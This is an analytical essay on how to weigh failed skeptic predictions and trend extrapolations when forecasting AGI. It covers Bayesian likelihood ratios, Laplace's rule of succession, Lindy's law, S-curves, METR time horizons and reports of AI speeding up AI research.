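The usual starting point for deep learning breaks this rule. People count from 2012 because a deep network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin that year, so they have picked the method after it began to succeed. Someone could as reasonably count doubts about whichever AI method was leading at the time, which in the 1960s was programming with explicit rules. Muehlhauser judged Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 criticism of those methods largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, though Dreyfus was wrong about chess. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suspected in 1961 that recognizing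 patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which many components share each function, much as they do in a neural network.

Expert systems were the leading method in the 1980s. AI researchers warned in 1984 that expectations were too high and might lead to an "AI winter", and the boom collapsed within a few years. So doubters of the leading method were broadly right twice before deep learning. Three methods are too few to give a base rate, but the class of leading methods is as natural a comparison as the class that begins in 2012, and it favors the doubters.

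Forecasters take the "outside view" when they set aside the details of a case and ask how a reference class of similar cases turned out. Daniel Kokotajlo grew suspicious of this vocabulary because people can choose a class to suit their conclusion. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, written in 2021 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he complained that people now used the phrase for extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or feeling that an idea sounded too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. His lists of things people call the outside view and things they call the inside view both included one well-known model of AI timelines.

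His main worry was that people trust these other methods because reference classes have a good reputation. Studies of forecasting support counting similar cases, but they don't show that a vague sense of weirdness improves a forecast. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method, for example "analogy" when the cases are few or only loosely similar. Some readers thought this went too far, because the phrase still marks a useful difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from causes.

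One reply to Kokotajlo proposed that past cases are an analogy for a new case, rather than a reference class, if the new case differs from them more than they differ from each other. By that rule, failed doubts about AI's ability to pass mathematics tests are a reference class for a doubt about the next mathematics test, but only an analogy for a doubt about whether AI can run a company.

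## How far a track record should move a belief

Once we have chosen comparable past doubts, we still have to work out how much their failure should change our minds. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio to get the new odds. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true.

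Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and a skeptic's prediction that deep learning won't do something by a given date fails with probability 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.4 if it is slow. Unlike the "never" claims discussed earlier, a prediction with a deadline can be proven right. A failed prediction is twice as likely if progress is fast, so after seeing one, someone who began with even odds should move to 2 to 1, or 67%, in favor of fast progress.

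A doubt has a 0.2 probability of holding up in the fast world and 0.6 in the slow one, so each doubt that holds up cuts the odds of the fast world to a third of what they were. A doubt that fails only doubles those odds, so one success for the skeptics outweighs one failure. Starting from even odds, the probability of the fast world rises to about 83% if seven of ten doubts fail. If six fail, it drops to 44%, even though the skeptics were wrong more often than right.

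Ten independent failures out of ten give a likelihood ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. That would raise a belief from 50% to 99.9%, or from 1% to about 91%. Evidence this strong would convince almost anyone, but a remembered list of failures is usually much weaker.

### Failures that share a cause

Multiplying by two for each failure is correct only if the doubts are independent within each world. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, translated 1902), Laplace thought the way probabilities combine misled people more than anything else in probability theory. For linked events, he multiplied the probability of the first by the probability of the second given the first.

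Suppose five of the ten doubts were about whether language models could answer various common-sense questions, and a single larger model answered them all. If the failure of the first doubt made the other four certain to fail in either world, those four add no evidence. If the other five failures also share one cause, the ten failures amount to two independent cases. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises a probability of 50% to 80%.

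The links may be looser than that. Suppose that after the first failure in each group, every further doubt fails with probability 0.95 in the fast world and 0.85 in the slow one. The ten failures then give a ratio of about 10, which is still good evidence but only about a hundredth of the 1,024 ratio.

Scoring mistakes also weaken a list. If its compiler marks a fifth of the correct doubts as failures, the probability that a doubt is recorded as a failure is 0.84 in the fast world and 0.52 in the slow one. Ten independent recorded failures then favor the fast world by a ratio of about 120. Aschenbrenner made this kind of mistake when he counted Caplan's bet as lost, and retelling makes such mistakes more likely. In Laplace's example, a story passes through 20 witnesses, each with a 90% chance of passing it on correctly, and the chance that it survives intact is less than one in eight.

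### How many doubts the speaker could choose from

When an advocate shows us ten failures, we learn that the advocate could find ten. The likelihood ratio should compare how likely the advocate was to find ten in each world, which depends on how many doubts there were to choose from. The table assumes that the doubts are independent and that the advocate presents ten failures whenever at least ten exist.

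| Doubts to choose from | Chance of finding ten failures, fast world | Same chance, slow world | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11% | 0.01% | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| 12 | 56% | 0.3% | 199 | 99.5% |
| 15 | 94% | 3.4% | 28 | 97% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 24% | 4 | 80% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 82% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 99.9% | 1.0 | 50% |

An advocate with 50 doubts to search could almost certainly find ten failures in either world, so the list is useless as evidence about which one we live in. The earlier example about memory had 200 invented predictions, far more than enough to produce such a list. But ten failures are strong evidence if the advocate shows that they came from a critic who made only 12 dated predictions.

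Readers who realize that an advocate picked the examples sometimes overreact and treat the list as a reason to expect slow progress. In *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* (2011), Scott Alexander explained why this is a mistake. People make some claims whether or not they are true. Learning that a claim is of this kind cancels the support it seemed to give, but gives us no reason to lower our belief below where it was before we heard the claim. Someone who gave fast progress a 50% chance before seeing a hand-picked list should return to 50%, not drop to 30%.

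### Laplace's rule of succession

We may care more about whether the next doubt will fail than about which world we live in. By Laplace's rule of succession, if something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it will happen on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If ten out of ten doubts have failed, the rule gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next one will fail too.

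In his simplest example, an urn holds two balls, and we draw one, put it back and draw again. Both draws are white, so either only one ball is white or both are. Two white draws have a probability of 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so if the two cases were equally likely at the start, they now have probabilities of 1/5 and 4/5. The chance that a third draw will be white is 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, which is 9/10.

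The rule of succession applies the same method to an unknown failure rate p. We start by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, weight each value by how probable it makes the record of s failures in n predictions, and take the average. That average is the integral of p^(s+1)(1 − p)^(n−s) divided by the integral of p^s(1 − p)^(n−s), both from 0 to 1, which simplifies to (s + 1)/(n + 2).

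Using the rule of succession and taking recorded history as 5,000 years, Laplace calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. Many later writers ridiculed him, but Zabell (1989) points out in *The Rule of Succession* that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands why the sun rises. The rule covers only what we can learn from repetition. Similarly, someone who knows why AI models have improved, and whether those causes are still at work, has more to go on than a count of failed skeptic predictions.

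The first assumption behind the rule is that all failure rates are equally likely at the start. The philosopher W. E. Johnson later derived a more general version, which for two outcomes is (s + k)/(n + 2k), where k can be any positive number. In Laplace's rule, k is 1. A larger k suits someone who starts out more confident that about half of all doubts fail. If ten out of ten doubts have failed, the chance that the next one will fail is 92% when k is 1 and 67% when k is 10. Reasonable people can disagree about k, but the choice matters less when the record is long.

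The rule also assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the same number of failures and successes is equally probable. Doubts about AI aren't exchangeable, because those that are easier to refute tend to be refuted first, so the remaining ones are harder to refute on average. The logician John Venn objected to the rule with examples in which past successes make further successes less likely. AI could be such an example if present methods work for only a limited set of tasks, because each success would leave fewer of those tasks.

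Laplace noted that if we change the coin at each throw, past throws are no guide to the next. Skeptics' mistakes about exams are still some evidence against the doubt that AI could run a company, because much of a company's work resembles tasks that AI already does. But they are weaker evidence than they would be against a doubt about another exam.

The total, n, has to include the doubts that held up. If an advocate lists ten failures out of 30 doubts, the rule gives 11/32, or 34%. Aschenbrenner's footnote doesn't give n, so nobody can apply the rule to it. Even a complete record needs adjusting for shared causes, because ten failures that amount to two independent cases give only 3/4.

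In the fast-and-slow example, the record can change the forecast even less. At even odds between the worlds, the next dated doubt has a 60% chance of failing. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the fast world raises this to 72%, and ten independent failures raise it to almost 80%. No record could raise it above 80%, because one doubt in five holds up even in the fast world.

### Judging the skeptic and judging the doubt

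A bad record can also make us distrust a skeptic, which is different from making us believe the opposite of what the skeptic says. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, explained the difference in his 2007 essay *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* and returned to it in a 2011 debate, Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. If a friend was wrong about 99% of yes-or-no controversies, you could reverse their answers and be right 99% of the time. But to be wrong that reliably, the friend would have to gather and process the evidence as well as someone who was nearly always right.

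Yudkowsky's other example is flying-saucer cults. However foolish their members are, the cults are evidence against alien visitors only if they are less likely to exist when aliens are visiting than when they aren't. We have no obvious reason to think so, so the cults shouldn't change our opinion about aliens.

Suppose a skeptic doubts nine out of ten proposed AI achievements and is no better or worse than chance at picking the ones AI will fail to reach. If AI goes on to reach 80% of all the achievements, the skeptic's doubts will be wrong 80% of the time. That record is evidence that AI usually succeeds, but when the skeptic doubts something new, the chance that AI will achieve it is still 80%.

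A skeptic's doubt is a reason to expect success only if the skeptic is more likely to doubt an achievement that AI will reach than one it won't. This could happen with published lists of silly answers, because critics choose faults that are easy to demonstrate and developers may then train their models to correct them. A doubt about one widely shared prompt might therefore be a sign that models will soon handle it. A broad doubt, such as LeCun's about learning from text alone, is much less likely to be such a sign.

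Who the skeptic is also matters. Alexander imagines two Mormon archaeologists with equally strange theories. One says Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, as many Mormons believe, and the other says Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. He would pay more attention to the second, who has no religious reason to believe her theory and so probably has some new evidence. Similarly, we learn more when Sutton, who defended general methods and computing power in *The Bitter Lesson*, doubts large language models than when Marcus doubts them again.

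Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) considers how much a speaker's reputation should matter once we have heard their reasons. Suppose a sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time it is on. If we know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it, so the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

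Yudkowsky thought that a complete argument screens off authority in a similar way. Experts tend to believe true things because they have seen good evidence, so their belief is a sign that the evidence exists. If we can examine that evidence ourselves, we learn little more from their belief. Anyone who can follow the figures on training data should therefore use them to judge the data wall, and give little weight to how often earlier doubters were wrong.

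Yudkowsky allowed that some reliance on authority always remains. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument omits, and may judge a difficult step better after decades of experience. One commenter replied that people rarely publish complete technical arguments for an audience that can follow them. Yudkowsky also made an exception to his advice for global warming, which he said involves so many different observations that people who check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to pick the right authority. Another commenter warned in 2024 that audiences often overestimate their ability to follow an argument, which helps skilled cranks win debates against experts.

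### Trusting people who were right early

In 2015, Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and was dismayed by how much they talked about AI. He wrote an article for Vox warning that a technology that didn't exist was drawing them away from helping poor people and animals. In his 2026 essay, Matthews says that he was clearly wrong and that, given their record, he now trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much more".

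He also examined why he had been wrong. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding to it, and he had distrusted any forecast that depended on imagination and extrapolation. This diagnosis is more useful than the fact that he lost the argument, because it identifies bad reasons for doubt that other people may still share. For example, insurers' lack of concern is weaker evidence against rapid progress than he had thought.

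Matthews's case for the community has a selection problem. He names people he met in 2015 who went on to do influential work on AI, including Chris Olah, who cofounded Anthropic. But he chose this community because it turned out to be right, and many other groups have made bold predictions about technology. If 20 such groups each had an independent 5% chance of being right by luck, the chance that at least one was right would be 64%. Matthews himself cites the Extropians, a group of futurists, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong.

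The later forecasts by Cotra and Wildeford are better evidence because they had dates and numbers, although Matthews also picked them out after the results were known. He acknowledges that trusting a whole community is a "blunt heuristic", and that its members disagree widely about AI. In 2015 they shared an openness to the idea that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. Being right about that doesn't show which of them is right about when AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

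Someone can also be right about AI's importance but overconfident about how it will arrive. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes this kind of criticism of Yudkowsky. In a later summary, its author says it was unreasonable in the early to mid-2000s to be very confident of a "fast take-off", a sudden jump in AI's abilities, because the arguments for it had significant gaps. Some people became more sympathetic to a slow take-off after others published the missing counterarguments.

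When someone predicts that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, Matthews now responds with extreme skepticism instead of outright dismissal, and he still thinks such growth isn't the most likely outcome. This modest change seems about right for the evidence he has, because a community's early success is a good reason to listen to its arguments but a much weaker reason to adopt its numerical forecasts.

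Someone who can't judge the arguments can reasonably defer more to a forecaster with a complete record on similar questions. A reader who knows little about AI and wants to predict next year's benchmark scores would do well to start from the median of a group like the one that forecast 2025. Nobody has a comparable record on AGI, because no forecast that it would arrive by a given date has ever proved correct.

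### What the failures add to the trend

Screening off applies to more than arguments and authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (1999) describes two geysers, about a mile apart, that erupt at irregular times but nearly always together. The likely explanation is a common underground source. In the entry's terms, such a cause screens off the correlation between two events if they are uncorrelated once we take the cause into account. If we could gauge the pressure at the source, seeing one geyser erupt would tell us little more about whether the other was erupting.

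AI's actual progress both raises the measured trend in its capabilities and makes skeptics' predictions fail. Someone who already knows how fast AI has improved could have predicted many of those failures from the trend and the thresholds the skeptics chose. Learning about these failures afterwards should therefore change this person's forecast very little.

Suppose the measured trend is nine times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. Seeing it would move even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. The correct answer would stay close to 90% after we considered the ten failures with shared causes, because they reflect the same progress as the trend. Multiplying the odds by 4 for those failures would count that progress twice and give 36 to 1, or 97%.

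Benchmark trends don't capture all the evidence in skeptics' failed predictions, because benchmarks don't cover everything and a model may have seen similar questions in training. A failed prediction about an ability that nobody had measured, such as reasoning about objects on a table, can therefore add some evidence beyond the trend. Failed predictions can add much more for someone who doesn't know the trend, which may be why the track-record argument appeals most to people who don't follow the technical evidence.

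Failed predictions can also show that skeptics misjudged what was holding AI back. Skeptics often predict that AI will fail at a task and explain why by naming something it lacks. A rising score shows only that the prediction was wrong, but how developers succeeded can also discredit the explanation. Dreyfus thought a chess program had to see at a glance what mattered on the board, but Deep Blue won by searching through possible moves instead.

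Suppose a critic says that language models make certain mistakes because their basic design is wrong. There might be a 10% chance that a larger model of the same design will stop making them if the critic is right, and a 60% chance if the critic is wrong. If the larger model does stop, the odds that the diagnosis is right fall to a sixth of what they were. Someone who thought it was 50% likely to be right should now put that at about 14%. This lowers our confidence in current doubts that rest on the same diagnosis, but it has little bearing on doubts about a data wall, which rest on a different one.

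### Why the date remains open

Even if we were nearly certain that we live in the fast world, we would not know when AGI will arrive. Suppose AGI, under a fixed definition, has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 in the fast world and 5% in the slow one, with higher chances for later dates. These figures are invented, like the two worlds' failure rates.

| AGI by the end of | Fast world | Slow world | At even odds | After a ratio of 4 | After a ratio of 1,024 |
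| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 30% | 5% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| 2040 | 65% | 20% | 43% | 56% | 65% |
| 2060 | 85% | 45% | 65% | 77% | 85% |

With these invented figures, ten independent failures out of ten raise the chance of AGI by 2030 from 18% to 30%. That is a large change for anyone making plans, but AGI still probably won't arrive by then, and there is a 15% chance that it won't have arrived by 2060. Other figures would give different dates. We can't use the list of failures to choose between them, because it is evidence of how often skeptics' doubts fail, not of how much work remains.

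AGI may also require many of the present doubts to fail, not just the next one. Zabell gives the formula for this under the rule of succession. If the first n of N cases have all gone the same way, the probability that the rest will too is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After ten failures out of ten, the chance that the next doubt will fail is 92%, but the chance that the next ten will all fail is 11/21, or 52%.

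In the fast world, where each independent doubt fails with probability 0.8, the chance that ten will all fail by their deadlines is 11%. Laplace's rule gives a higher figure because it allows for the possibility that nearly every doubt fails. If the remaining obstacles are linked, as believers in scaling argue, the 11% is too low, perhaps by a lot. But then the past failures probably had shared causes too, which would make ten of them much weaker evidence than ten independent failures.

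## What extrapolating a trend requires

Even if skeptics have misjudged deep learning, a forecaster still needs a reason to expect its progress to continue. Anyone who knows the measured trend has already accounted for most of the skeptics' failures, so the forecast has to rest on the trend itself. Extrapolating it requires knowing what it measures, what has been driving it, and how well similar forecasts have worked.

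### The main trends in late 2026

METR's time horizons are probably the most widely cited measure of AI progress. METR gives AI agents well-defined tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve for each model to estimate its chance of success on tasks of different lengths. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this isn't how long the model can work on its own, because models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

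In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and it stood at about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Over a year, the horizon would grow tenfold at the newer rate, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier one.

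The doubling time is much better established than any single model's horizon. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months.

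An error that grows with the length of the task would be worse, because it would change the slope of the trend. For example, METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this. Long tasks are also expensive to time. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

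Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

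The other main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Old benchmarks become too easy and new ones start out too hard, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Epoch AI therefore estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using models tested on several of the same benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The points have no meaning outside the scale, so nobody can look up what a model scoring 200 could do.

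Progress on both measures had sped up by the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on four measures and tested them on later results, up to a year ahead. The measures were the Epoch index, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools. On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast (on a logarithmic scale for METR's horizons). Progress on WeirdML had not sped up.

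According to Epoch AI, the speed-up likely comes from reinforcement learning, which companies use as part of training reasoning models. A model tries many answers, and the training rewards the right ones. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and the three measures that sped up consist mostly of such tasks. Several other accelerating curves predicted the later results nearly as well. Such curves can give almost the same forecasts for the next six months and vastly different ones for ten years out, so the test gives little guidance about the 2030s.

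### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI makes AI researchers faster, progress could continue even after its present causes weaken. The evidence from the companies conflicts. According to Decrypt's October 2026 account of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on a new model, Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress from AI. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

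The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Anthropic. After unusually deep access to the company's data, METR concluded that AI was already speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the increase.

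Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR was still able to publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, which makes the report considerably more credible than a company's own account. Both findings could be right. Anthropic may use AI more effectively than Google does, or its researchers may have had more work that AI could take over.

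Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with October's report, unless the situation changed within weeks or he was thinking more of faster releases than of faster gains in ability. The October figures deserve more weight than a remark in an interview.

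Even a real doubling of speed doesn't imply that progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate out of control. He thinks METR's finding strongly supports the first claim. The finding also rules out the view, which he has seen economists endorse, that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra computing power, since Anthropic sped up mostly through extra labour. But researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a shortage could still start to limit progress later. Davidson thinks it could go either way.

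### The argument over S-shaped curves

Skeptics often respond to a steep graph by pointing out that all exponential growth eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Scott Alexander addressed this argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He agreed that growth must end, citing epidemics and the airspeed record as examples, but objected that people tend to declare that it is ending whenever they happen to look at the graph.

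His examples of premature announcements include the United Nations' repeated predictions that falling birth rates would level off, and forecasts of solar power. The most recent is a paper in which a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and predicted how they would continue. The next model's time horizon was well above the predicted curve.

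The mathematics of S-curves explains why such fits go wrong so easily. The standard S-curve, the logistic, has a ceiling L and a midpoint t₀ at which growth is fastest:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Long before its midpoint t₀, a logistic curve with ceiling L and growth rate k is almost exactly the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). If we double the ceiling and move the midpoint one doubling time later, the early part of the curve hardly changes. We can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data, but not the ceiling, which is what the skeptic and the believer disagree about. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data, since small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

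The same formula is also a problem for people who expect the trend to continue. An S-curve falls short of the matching exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below, a gap too small to notice in METR's measurements, where errors of a factor of two are normal. The gap reaches a factor of two only at the midpoint, just as growth begins to slow. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 10% of the ceiling to the midpoint would take less than a year. So the lack of a visible slowdown in METR's data is good evidence that the ceiling is not immediately ahead, but weak evidence that it is more than a year or two away.

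Alexander hand-picked his examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often forecasts of a slowdown are wrong. The Wharton team's failed forecast discredits only their own curve.

### Lindy's law

Alexander knows that examples are not enough, and says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. An epidemiologist can forecast an epidemic from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For someone without such an understanding of AI, he proposes Lindy's law as a default, under which a process will probably last about as long again as it already has.

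The law follows from the assumption that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life. Let *a* be the trend's age and *u* the fraction of its life that has passed. The trend's whole life is then *a*/*u*, so it has *a*/*u* − *a* left. This is more than *t* whenever *u* is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*). Since *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of that is also *a*/(*a* + *t*).

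The probability is one half when *t* equals *a*, so the median time remaining is the trend's present age. Letting *u* run from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a 90% range for the remaining life, from *a*/19 to 19*a*. Alexander counts seven years from 2019, the usual starting date for the era of scaling. The chance that the trend ends within two more years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%, as he says. The 90% range is about four months to 133 years.

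Alexander also writes that a process will "on average" continue for as long as it already has. That is true of the median, but the mean is infinite, because the probability of lasting another t years falls too slowly as t grows.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. Someone could date it from 2012, when a deep network won the image-recognition contest, or from 2024, when the first reasoning models came out and growth sped up:

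| Start of the trend | Still going after 2 more years | After 5 | After 10 | Median end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 88% | 74% | 58% | 2040 |
| 2019 | 78% | 58% | 41% | 2033 |
| 2024 | 50% | 29% | 17% | 2028 |

These rows are compatible because they describe different trends. Deep learning could keep improving until 2040 even if the rapid growth that began with reasoning models ends in 2028. But forecasts of AGI by 2028 or 2030 usually rely on the recent, faster growth, which is the trend that Lindy's law supports least.

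The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People argue about a trend when it has become spectacular, and if trends tend to become spectacular shortly before they end, as financial bubbles do, Lindy's law will overestimate the time remaining. The bias could also go the other way, if people notice important technologies early. And the law applies only when we know nothing else about how long something will last. By Lindy's law, a 90-year-old woman has an even chance of living to 180, but we know that's wrong because we know how long people live. We know less about the limits on AI progress, but we do know something about the chips, electricity and money it requires.

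Alexander accepts most of this. He offers the law as a challenge to people who treat AI as a black box and still predict that it will stop short of some alarming level. They need either a model of what will stop it or a reason to expect less than the default. That is fair, but the law gives no more support to someone who treats AI as a black box and predicts AGI in 2028, because that prediction depends on how high the trend will go and the law only estimates how long it will last.

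### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, a reply to Alexander, Runchey asks why so few people demand models that specify in advance what would prove them wrong. He complains that METR fits an exponential and estimates a doubling time, but never specifies what observation would make it abandon the exponential instead of adjusting the doubling time.

Runchey's preferred example comes from Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial bubbles. Applied to time horizons, Sornette's model sets the logarithm of the horizon equal to A + B(t_c − t)^m, plus an oscillation that speeds up as a critical date t_c approaches. If m is 1 and there is no oscillation, this is ordinary exponential growth. If m is between 0 and 1, growth keeps getting steeper until t_c, when the trend has to change. A forecaster using the model could therefore be wrong about t_c, m, or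 the oscillation, and could discover an error in m or the oscillation before t_c arrived.

Runchey did not fit the model, because it has seven adjustable numbers and METR's data are too few to estimate them. This is a serious weakness, because a formula with seven adjustable numbers can follow many different histories, and if t_c passes without incident, the forecaster can fit a later one. A forecast is refutable when the forecaster publicly commits to what would refute it, which is just as possible with a plain exponential. From 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months implies a horizon of about 350 hours at the end of 2027. Someone who expects that trend to continue could announce now that a horizon under 100 hours at that date would refute the forecast.

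One can also test a method of extrapolation on past data, as J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did for technology costs in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. The drift is the average percentage by which the cost falls each year, and a random shock makes each year's change differ from that average. The shocks are permanent because each year's change starts from the previous year's actual cost.

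A forecaster who uses this model makes two kinds of error. The future shocks pile up, and the forecaster has also estimated the drift from limited data, so any mistake in it grows with every year ahead. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation K, and the forecaster has *n* years of data, the standard deviation of a forecast T years ahead is

K × √(T + T²/n)

With five years of data, the typical forecast error is about 1.1K after one year, 3.2K after five years, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty. Accumulated shocks contribute most of the error before five years, and uncertainty about the drift contributes most after that. Farmer and Lafond also worked out a version with correlated shocks, which make the errors larger.

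For many past dates, they then used only the data available at that date to forecast the later costs of 53 technologies, and compared thousands of these forecasts with what happened. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and for how far ahead each forecast was, the errors followed nearly the same distribution across very different technologies. That gave them a reason to trust the error bars on their subsequent forecast of solar panel prices.

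A justified extrapolation of falling costs requires a class of past trends, a forecasting rule fixed beforehand, and a measure of the rule's errors. It doesn't require knowing exactly why costs fall. Farmer and Lafond's work meets these requirements, but they used technologies with long records of falling costs, so their results are a poorer guide to technologies that stall early.

Nobody has a comparable collection for AI. The nearest thing is Epoch AI's test on later data, which covers only four measures that overlap a good deal and forecasts of no more than twelve months. It supports using recent trends to forecast the next year of benchmark results, but we have no record of past errors for ten-year forecasts.

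Extrapolating a trend even one year ahead is uncertain, as Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows. In January 2026 she forecast METR's longest 50% horizon for the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 in case recent growth was faster. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours. That figure comes from a different set of tasks, but it is close to her original median, so she may have given up on a decent forecast too soon.

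### From a trend to a date for AGI

To turn a time horizon into a date for AGI, a forecaster has to assume how long a horizon AGI requires, how fast the horizon will grow, and how well METR's tasks represent real work. The table shows when a horizon growing exponentially from 27 hours in November 2026 would reach three possible thresholds. The last two columns assume that horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks.

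| Threshold, in working time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 3.6 months, real work | Every 7 months, real work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month (167 hours) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 2028 | 2030 | 2030 | 2033 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 2029 | 2032 | 2031 | 2035 |

All of these dates assume that growth continues without interruption, and they still range over eight years.

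*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is the source of the factor of 33. It compares extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on research tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolated figures from the Epoch index, which may not convert neatly into hours, and some tasks that employees give to AI may be impossible for anyone. He also argues that the gap is widening. If so, even the later dates in the table are too early.

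The gap is not surprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has fully spelled out. Horizons also vary by field. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to look at a screen and operate a computer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people use the graph, which they often post as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

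METR has also begun to test judgement. In its November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. But AI would need these skills before a company could hand its research over to it, and no one has measured them for long enough to extrapolate.

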